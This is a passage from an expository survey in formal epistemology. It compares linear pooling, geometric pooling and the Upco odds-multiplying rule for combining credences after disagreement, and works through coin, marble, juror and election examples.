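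Suppose everyone starts out regarding every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, and two experts each watch a different 10 tosses and see 8 heads. Each then has credence 9/12, or 0.75, that the next toss will land heads. Someone who had seen all 20 tosses would have credence 17/22, or about 0.77. Getting this from the experts' credences requires giving each a weight of 12/22 and the starting credence of 0.5 a weight of −2/22. The weight is negative because both experts' credences already include the starting credence, which would otherwise count twice.

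Bradley published a related paper in 2018, but Dawid and Mortera (2020), in *Resolving some contradictions in the theory of linear opinion pools*, found a mathematical error that invalidates its main result. The proof above doesn't rely on that result.

Letting the weights vary with the forecasts doesn't help. Wroński and Gyenis (2024), in *How to serve two epistemic masters*, extend the result to every rule that puts your credence strictly between two different forecasts and leaves it at a shared one, as long as there are finitely many possible forecasts. This includes geometric pooling over rain and no rain. Suppose Al gives the highest forecast that either person ever gives. If Bert might give a lower one, hearing him could only lower your credence, so you shouldn't have adopted Al's forecast before hearing Bert's. Bert must therefore agree whenever Al gives the highest forecast, and vice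 versa. The same argument then applies to the next highest forecast, and so on down.

One solution is to trust the experts slightly less than fully. In one of Wroński and Gyenis's examples, the forecasters disagree only 4% of the time, and you can average their forecasts while deferring fully to one and coming within 0.002 of full deference to the other. Gallow would rather give up deferring to each expert individually. If Al and Bert can each say only 1/3 or 2/3, you might move to 5/12 on hearing Al say 1/3, because Bert may still say 2/3. You could also rank the experts and ignore Bert once you have heard Al. Or you could use a rule such as Upco, which multiplies odds and sometimes gives a credence outside the range of the two forecasts. Wroński and Gyenis show that Upco allows full deference to both experts in some cases, though in others it rules out deferring to an expert to whom you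 could defer if you averaged.

None of this conflicts with the earlier rain example, in which a likelihood ratio of 2.25 took you from 0.4 to the midpoint of 0.6. That was one pair of credences, and the theorem concerns a policy for every pair. You can even plan to average with one peer whatever she reports. Romeijn (2020), in *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling*, works out the likelihoods this requires. If your credence is r, hers is q and her weight is w, the likelihood ratio has to be

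$$\frac{1-w+wq/r}{1+w(r-q)/(1-r)}$$

which is 2.25 when r is 0.4, q is 0.8 and w is 1/2. You must also expect her report to equal your own credence on average. But you don't defer to her: when she says 0.8, you go to 0.6.

### What happens to the evidence

Suppose you and a colleague both start by treating every bias of a coin as equally likely. You see 70 heads in 100 tosses, and she sees 30 heads in another 100. Together you have seen 100 heads in 200 tosses, which is strong evidence that the coin is roughly fair. But if you average your credences about the bias, you get two separate peaks, near 0.7 and 0.3, and only about a 2% credence that the bias is between 0.4 and 0.6.

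Geometric pooling does much better. Your credence in a bias of t is proportional to t⁷⁰(1 − t)³⁰, and hers to t³⁰(1 − t)⁷⁰. The square root of the product is t⁵⁰(1 − t)⁵⁰, which matches seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. This puts about 96% of your credence between 0.4 and 0.6, whereas the full 200 tosses would put more than 99% there. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, prove that whenever two people share a prior, geometric pooling shifts their credence in the direction the combined evidence supports, but only as much as half as much evidence would.

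Using exponents of 1 instead of 1/2 would recover all 200 tosses. But if you and your colleague kept tossing and comparing credences, you would count the early tosses again each time, a distortion that exponents of 1/2 avoid.

The loss grows with the size of the group. In simulations by Douven, 50 people repeatedly tossed a coin, updated, and pooled geometrically with others whose opinions were close enough to theirs. Groups whose members overreacted to their own tosses, by giving extra credence to whichever bias best fitted the tosses, often did better than groups whose members conditionalized. Pettigrew and Weisberg explain that pooling among 50 people shrinks the weight of each person's evidence to a fiftieth, so overreacting partly makes up for the loss. They show that groups would do better still, on average, if each person treated every toss as 50 tosses and then pooled with everyone.

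The result of pooling depends on which credences you pool as well as on the method. If you and your colleague average your credences that the next toss will land heads, you get 0.5, the same credence you get by geometrically pooling your credences about the coin's bias. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that these two methods agree on the next toss whenever the samples are the same size and the shared prior is a Beta distribution.

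Baccelli and Stewart argued for geometric pooling in 2023 using credences about whole sequences of coin tosses. Suppose two people with the same prior consider two tosses. One sees the first coin land heads and the other sees the second land tails. Each gives credence 0 to the sequences they have ruled out. Geometric pooling keeps those zeros, so it gives credence 1 to "heads, tails", the only sequence left. This veto is an advantage here because averaging can still leave credence on "heads, heads" and "tails, tails", which the combined evidence rules out. More generally, if two people share a prior and learn different facts of this kind, geometric pooling gives the same result as conditionalizing the prior on both facts.

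Pettigrew and Weisberg raise three objections to geometric pooling. First, other rules give the same result, including one based on harmonic means. Second, if the two people have different priors, geometric pooling mixes the priors too, even if you wanted only the other person's evidence. Third, you need the other person's credence in every sequence to use the rule. If her prior ruled nothing out, you can infer what she saw from the sequences she now gives zero credence, and conditionalize on that instead. The last objection seems the most damaging, because it means the rule adds little in the cases where it works perfectly.

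### Accuracy and compromise

The best-known recent argument for linear pooling is based on accuracy. One standard measure of inaccuracy, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between your credences and the truth, counting true propositions as 1 and false ones as 0. By this measure, you expect other credences to be less accurate the greater their squared distance from your own.

In the earlier example of two people with credences of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), the linear pool, (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), is at a squared distance of 0.045 from each person's credences, while the geometric pool, roughly (0.56, 0.22, 0.22), is at a squared distance of 0.050. Both people therefore expect the linear pool to be more accurate. Pettigrew proved in 2019 that, for a wide class of accuracy measures, there is an alternative that every member of a group expects to be more accurate than the group's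 credences if and only if those credences aren't a weighted average of the members' credences.

The argument doesn't count against the geometric pool of 0.4 and 0.8, which is 0.62, because 0.62 is also a weighted average of the two. Elkin and Pettigrew also restrict the argument to credences that a group's members have to endorse. If you are revising your own credence after a disagreement, it doesn't matter whether your peer would approve of the result.

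They offer another argument that does apply to someone consulting experts. Three people guess that a marrow weighs 100, 94 and 93 kilograms, and it turns out to weigh 91. Their squared errors average 31.3, but the squared error of their average guess is 21.8. Whenever people's guesses differ, averaging them beats picking one person at random, and straight averaging is the only rule that guarantees this. But beating a random pick is a low standard. Two of the three people guessed better than the average did, and the guarantee doesn't show how averaging compares with conditionalizing on the experts' reports.

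A group might instead look for the credences closest overall to those of its members, but the answer depends on how you measure distance. Minimizing the total squared distance gives the straight average, while minimizing the generalized Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory, gives the equal-weight geometric pool.

Elkin and Pettigrew conclude that no single rule suits every purpose. They also consider letting a group keep all its members' credences as a set instead of combining them into one number. This satisfies every condition on their list, including commuting with conditionalization and preserving independence. But it gives no way to discount someone with absurd views, and one extremist can stretch the group's range to almost the whole interval from 0 to 1.

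Dietrich and List base the choice of pooling rule on why people disagree. They think linear pooling can be justified as a fair procedure, but not as a way of using evidence. Geometric pooling suits people who interpret the same information differently, because if they all arrive at a credence of 0.9, the group has no reason to adopt a different one. If each person reached 0.9 from separate private information, the group has more evidence than any one member, and Dietrich and List recommend multiplying credences instead.

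## Multiplying odds: the Upco rule and synergy

A doctor calculates the drug dose for a patient and has credence 0.97 that it is right. An equally good colleague does the calculation separately and reaches the same dose, with credence 0.96. If the first doctor averages the two credences, hers falls to 0.965. Christensen, who described this case in 2009, thinks she should instead become more confident and can do so while giving her colleague's opinion equal weight.

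Easwaran and colleagues call this *synergy*, meaning that the new credence lies outside the range of the credences that went into it. Averaging can never produce synergy. Eder, in *Disagreement in a Group*, counts this as one of two main challenges to averaging. The other is that averaging ignores people's evidence.

The argument for synergy needs only a weak assumption. Suppose you and a friend watch a close horse race, each of you has credence 0.8 that horse A won, and you think your friend is more likely to say 0.8 if A won than if A lost. The likelihood ratio of her report is above 1, so conditionalizing on it raises your credence, whether you started at 0.3 or at 0.8. To stay at 0.8, you would have to think she was just as likely to say 0.8 if A lost as if A won. That would make sense if she got the figure from you, but not if she watched the race herself.

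### The rule

Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others", assigns a value to this likelihood ratio. Suppose your peer rounds her credences to the nearest tenth. You think that her chance of reporting q is proportional to q if A is true, and to 1 − q if A is false. The eleven possible reports, from 0 to 1, sum to 5.5, so her chance of reporting 0.8 is 0.8/5.5 (or 8/55) if A is true and 0.2/5.5 (or 2/55) if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 4, which is also the odds that correspond to 0.8. The same holds for her other reports, so if your credence is p, you multiply your odds by hers:

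$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(A)}{P_{\text{new}}(\neg A)}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Converted back into a credence, this is

$$P_{\text{new}}(A)=\frac{pq}{pq+(1-p)(1-q)}$$

The doctors' odds are about 32.3 and 24. Their product is 776, which gives a credence of about 0.9987.

Only the ratio matters, not the individual chances. Your peer might be so cautious that she almost always reports something close to 0.5, but the answer is the same as long as her rare reports of 0.8 are four times as likely when A is true as when it is false. You would expect this ratio from someone who is right 80% of the time when she says 0.8, on questions where A is true half the time. Boole published the formula in 1857 in a paper on testimony, and Morris's rule for calibrated experts also multiplies credences.

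| Your credence | Peer's credence | Average | Upco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

You and your peer swap credences between the first two rows, and the result stays the same. On Easwaran and colleagues' reading, equal weight requires only this symmetry, so two peers need not move equally far. In the fourth row, you move by 0.46 and your peer by only 0.04, because a credence of 0.9 suggests much stronger evidence than a credence of 0.4 does. If your peer had held 0.4 and you 0.9, she would have moved by 0.46 and you by 0.04.

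They also explain why so many philosophers equate equal weight with averaging. The usual examples are like the third row, where one person is as confident of A as the other is of not-A. Any rule that treats the two people alike, and treats A and not-A alike, gives 0.5 in such a case, so these examples can't show which rule is right.

The order in which you meet your peers makes no difference to your final credence, because multiplication can be done in any order. If you start at 0.3 and meet peers at 0.5 and 0.8, you end at about 0.63 whichever you meet first. You also don't need to remember how many peers you have already met.

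The odds grow fast when many peers agree. If ten jurors who are each right 80% of the time all vote for A, the odds for A are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. Opposing votes cancel, so a vote of 1,010 to 1,000 gives the same odds. Averaging the jurors' credences gives 0.8 for the unanimous jury and about 0.5 for the divided one. Easwaran and colleagues defend Upco's answer as correct for independent jurors, though they grant that many people would find the unanimous jury more convincing. Those people may be right about real juries. If 2,010 jurors were independent and 80% reliable, about 1,600 should have voted the same way, so a nearly even split is a strong reason to doubt their independence or reliability.

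### Choosing the possibilities

For a partition into possibilities A₁ to Aₖ, you multiply the credences in each possibility and rescale:

$$P_{\text{new}}(A_i)=\frac{p_i\,q_i}{\sum_j p_j\,q_j}$$

Easwaran and colleagues use this version to argue against irrelevance of alternatives, the principle that your new credence in a proposition depends only on the old credences in it. Suppose you and a peer watch a race between horses A, B and C. If you both give each horse 1/3, neither of you has a reason to change. But suppose you each have independent evidence that strongly favours B over C, so that you both give A 1/3, B almost 2/3 and C almost nothing. You should both now become more confident of B. Since C's credence is already close to zero, A's has to fall, and Upco takes it from 1/3 to about 0.2. Your new credence in A should therefore differ between the two cases, even though you both started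 with 1/3 in each.

A drawback of Upco is that the result depends on how you divide up the possibilities. Suppose two people each give a fair die a 1/6 chance of landing on six. If they apply Upco to "six" and "not six", they multiply odds of 1/5 by 1/5 and end up with a credence of 1/26. If they apply it to all six faces, they stay at 1/6. The two-way partition can also discard information. Suppose you have no idea when Bob's birthday is, and Alice tells you that it is either April 8 or April 9, with credence 0.5 in each. If you apply Upco to "April 8" and "not April 8", your credence in April 8 stays at 1/365. If you apply it to all 365 days, your credence in April 8 rises to 0.5.

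A finer partition can make Upco's result worse. Suppose you and a peer draw a coin from an urn in which some coins are fair and the rest have a 2/3 chance of landing heads. You have different evidence about the mixture, and you both have credence 0.6 that the coin will land heads tomorrow. Upco gives heads 0.69 when applied to heads and tails, which can't be right for a coin whose chance of heads is at most 2/3. Dividing the possibilities into four, by type of coin and by result, gives 0.71, which is even further above 2/3.

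Applying the rule to the two types of coin fixes the problem. A credence of 0.6 in heads means each of you has credence 0.6 that the coin is biased. Upco raises that credence to 0.692, and your credence in heads becomes 0.692 × 2/3 + 0.308 × 1/2, or about 0.615. (The paper gives 0.63, but its own numbers yield 0.615.) Easwaran and colleagues recommend using the coarser partition in such cases if your peer's opinion is sensitive only to which of its possibilities is true. Your peer may know something about the coin, but given its type, she is no more likely to expect heads if it will land heads than if it will land tails.

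Their other example is a hike with the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who wrote that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. You see a tree and give beech, elm, fir and spruce credences of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. Putnam's are 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. He can presumably tell a deciduous tree from a conifer, so you combine only the two credences in "deciduous", your 0.7 and his 0.6, and get 0.78. You then divide this between beech and elm in your original ratio of six to one.

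### Counting evidence twice

Upco gives the right answer when peers' reports are independent, given the truth about A. Weatherson (2021), in *Mixing Expert Opinion*, describes a case where this holds exactly. An urn contains 25 black and 25 white marbles. Carmen secretly marks one and puts it in a jar with nine others drawn at random. Ivy looks at the jar but doesn't know which marble is marked, so her credence that the marked marble is white is the proportion of white marbles she sees. Carmen then replaces the nine unmarked marbles with a new random nine and shows the jar to Zack. If Ivy and Zack both report 0.7, you know that each saw seven white marbles. Conditionalizing on this gives 0.845, exactly as Upco does.

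Peers who have already talked to each other are not independent. Suppose you have credence 0.8 and two peers have 0.6 each. The odds are 4, 1.5 and 1.5, which multiply to 9, or a credence of 0.90. But if the two peers update on each other before you meet them, each arrives with odds of 2.25. Upco then gives you odds of 20.25, or a credence of 0.95, because each peer's original opinion now counts twice. Easwaran and colleagues correct for this double counting by using weights as exponents on the odds. Geometric pooling also uses weights as exponents, but here they don't have to sum to 1. Giving each of the two peers a weight of 1/2 returns your credence to 0.90.

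Using weights to reflect expertise has an odd side effect. If you have credence 0.5 and give a peer at 0.8 a weight of 2, you move to 0.94. You trust her more than yourself, but you also think she has underestimated the strength of her own evidence. Easwaran and colleagues don't know whether any way of weighting avoids this.

Shared background knowledge requires a different correction. Suppose you and two friends live in Southern California, where 80% of days are sunny, and you all have credence 0.8 that Saturday will be sunny. If this is all you know, you have nothing to learn from one another, but Upco multiplies your odds, 4 × 4 × 4, and gives a credence of 0.985. This happens because Upco treats 0.5 as the neutral point, the credence that counts as no evidence either way. Here the neutral point should be 0.8, so you divide each friend's odds by 4 before multiplying them by your own, and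 you stay at 0.8. If your friends had instead read separate forecasts and moved to 0.9, your new odds would be 4 × 9/4 × 9/4, which is a credence of about 0.95.

You can also move the neutral point for one person. A basketball fan may be so optimistic that you treat her credence of 0.6 in a win as no evidence, and update only when her credence is higher or lower. If you use your own credence as the neutral point, your credence cancels out and you adopt hers. This suits a case in which the two of you agreed on a credence and she then learned more.

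These repairs require you to know what your peers have in common, but often you know only roughly how much they share. In a second version of the marble game, Carmen replaces only some of the unmarked marbles before Zack looks. Weatherson found that the correct answer lies close to a mixture of the geometric pool and Upco, weighted by how much of the evidence is shared and how much is separate. If Ivy and Zack both report 0.7 and share about half their evidence, the mixture gives 0.77. In a third version, one expert sees twenty marbles and the other sees only ten of those twenty, but you don't know who saw more. If they report 0.7 and 0.9, you should move to about 0.9, whereas Upco gives 0.95.

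### Peers with the same evidence

Easwaran and colleagues argue that Upco can be useful even in the classic form of peer disagreement, where both people have all the same evidence, because the two can still make independent mistakes in judging it.

The two friends in the restaurant see the same bill, but a slip in mental arithmetic by one doesn't make a slip by the other more likely, so Upco can be applied directly to the possible shares. If one is as confident of $43 as the other is of $45, and their credences otherwise mirror each other, the two answers end up equally probable. If both had got $43, each would become more confident of it. Easwaran and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Upco treats all wrong answers as equally easy to reach. This is plausible for shares between $40 and $45, but someone whose true share is $44 is very unlikely to become confident that it is $385.

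Weather data, unlike the figures on a bill, don't determine the right answer. Suppose two meteorologists study the same data and both have credence 0.55 in rain. Each is sure that the data support a credence of either 0.6 or 0.4, and is 75% confident that it is 0.6. Their opinions are independent evidence about what the data support, but not about whether it will rain. Easwaran and colleagues therefore apply Upco to the two hypotheses about the data, which raises each meteorologist's confidence in 0.6 from 75% to 90%. Their credence in rain becomes 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.58. Applying Upco to rain itself would give 0.599. The gap widens as more meteorologists agree, because applying Upco to the hypotheses about the data can never raise their credence in rain above 0.6, while applying it to rain itself can raise it close to 1.

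If the meteorologists had credences of 0.55 and 0.45, each with the same 75% confidence in their own reading, they would meet at 0.5. But suppose the first was certain that the data supported 0.55, while the second gave this a 1/3 chance and gave 0.4 a 2/3 chance. Their credences in rain would still be 0.55 and 0.45, yet both should end up at 0.55. So with shared evidence, two reported credences may not be enough to apply the rule, because you also need to know how sure each person is about what the evidence supports, which people seldom say. Eder's method for groups goes further and combines people's evidence and their ways of reasoning from it, instead of their credences alone.

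The assumption of independent mistakes is also open to challenge. In the *Episteme* article *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, Mulligan imagines three professional gamblers. Two judge horses by how they look on the morning of the race, and the third uses a mathematical system and historical data. All three win equally often, so they are peers, but the two who share a method tend to win and lose together. If one of these two hears the same credence from the other two gamblers, Upco counts both reports equally, although the report from the gambler who shares his method should move him less.

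Mulligan thinks dependence of this kind is so common that any acceptable rule must be able to model it. He proposes asking how likely each report is, given the truth and the reports already heard. He admits that this full Bayesian calculation may be onerous, and suggests simplified models that decision theorists developed in the 1970s and 1980s. Easwaran and colleagues leave open whether any simple formula can handle correlated peers. Their weights help if you can guess the degree of overlap. Without the weights, Upco will make people overconfident whenever their mistakes tend to coincide.

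### Opinions about chance

Upco's likelihoods, such as the 8/55 chance that a peer says 0.8, can look arbitrary. In *Updating on the evidence of others*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024) respond by showing that when people's credences concern objective chances, such as the bias of a coin, applying Upco is equivalent to conditionalizing on the other person's evidence. Dietrich proved a more general form of this result in 2010.

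In the earlier example, you and a colleague each saw 100 tosses of a coin. Multiplying your credences about its bias by hers takes all 200 tosses into account, even though she told you only her credences, because the tosses are independent given the bias.

This requires your evidence to be independent of hers given each hypothesis about chance, so it fails if you both watched the same tosses. Your colleague must also have started with equal credences, or you must know her starting credences so that you can divide them out. Otherwise, Upco combines her starting credences with yours as well as adding her evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg think you may welcome this if you believe she had good reasons for her starting credences.

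The result doesn't carry over to credences about the next toss. The two experts each saw 8 heads in 10 tosses, so each had credence 0.75 in heads on the next one. Upco combines these credences into 0.90, but all 20 tosses together support only 0.77.

### The order of sources

A newspaper column about one candidate may also affect what you think about others. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, ask how you should combine your credence with a columnist's if you then have to revise the rest of your beliefs. For that second step they use *Jeffrey conditionalization*. If your credence in E changes to x, your new credence in any other claim H is

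$$P_{\text{new}}(H)=P(H\mid E)\,x+P(H\mid\neg E)\,(1-x)$$

You keep your opinions about what is likely if E is true and what is likely if E is false, and change only how much weight each gets. The hiker did this by keeping the six-to-one ratio between beech and elm.

In their example, you have credence 0.4 that candidate X will win, and one columnist has 0.8. Let Y be a candidate for another seat. You have credence 0.5 that Y will win, and a second columnist has 0.6. You use Upco for each column and then revise your other credences:

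| | Both win | Only X wins | Only Y wins | Neither wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3/10 | 1/10 | 2/10 | 4/10 |
| After the column on X only | 6/11 | 2/11 | 1/11 | 2/11 |
| After the column on Y only | 9/25 | 2/25 | 6/25 | 8/25 |
| After both, in either order | 18/29 | 4/29 | 3/29 | 4/29 |

The order makes no difference because each column only multiplies the proportions you started with, 3 : 1 : 2 : 4. The column on X multiplies the first two numbers by 8 and the last two by 2. The column on Y multiplies the first and third by 6 and the others by 4. With averaging, your final credence that Y will win is 0.59 if you read the column on X first and 0.63 if you read it second.

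Field had proved in 1978 that a formula equivalent to Upco makes the order irrelevant, though he was writing about sensory experience, not other people's opinions. Pettigrew and Weisberg add that among rules that meet four conditions, only Upco does so in every case. The rule must be symmetric between the two people. It must be continuous, so that the result never jumps as a credence changes gradually. It must be monotonic, meaning that if one person is at 0.5, the result rises with the other's credence. And it must preserve uniformity, so that two people at 0.5 stay there. Linear and geometric pooling also meet these conditions, but the order can affect their results.

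Symmetry excludes cases in which one person is better informed. It also excludes the rule of never changing your mind, which makes order trivially irrelevant. Continuity excludes rules that give a credence extra weight once it is high enough to count as a belief. The theorem also assumes that the result depends only on the two credences, not on what they are about. Together with uniformity, this assumption excludes most of the repairs that Easwaran and colleagues propose. With a neutral point of 0.8, for example, two people at 0.5 would move to 0.2.

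Jeffrey conditionalization also has to be appropriate. If the columnist expects X to win because of a national swing towards X's party, her opinion tells you something about Y that you would not learn from X's winning alone, and the formula leaves this out. Sometimes the order should matter, as when Pettigrew and Weisberg imagine a pundit who takes offence at being consulted second and adopts wild views. Getting the same answer in either order also doesn't show that the answer is right. If both columnists rely on the same poll, Upco counts that poll twice whichever column you read first.
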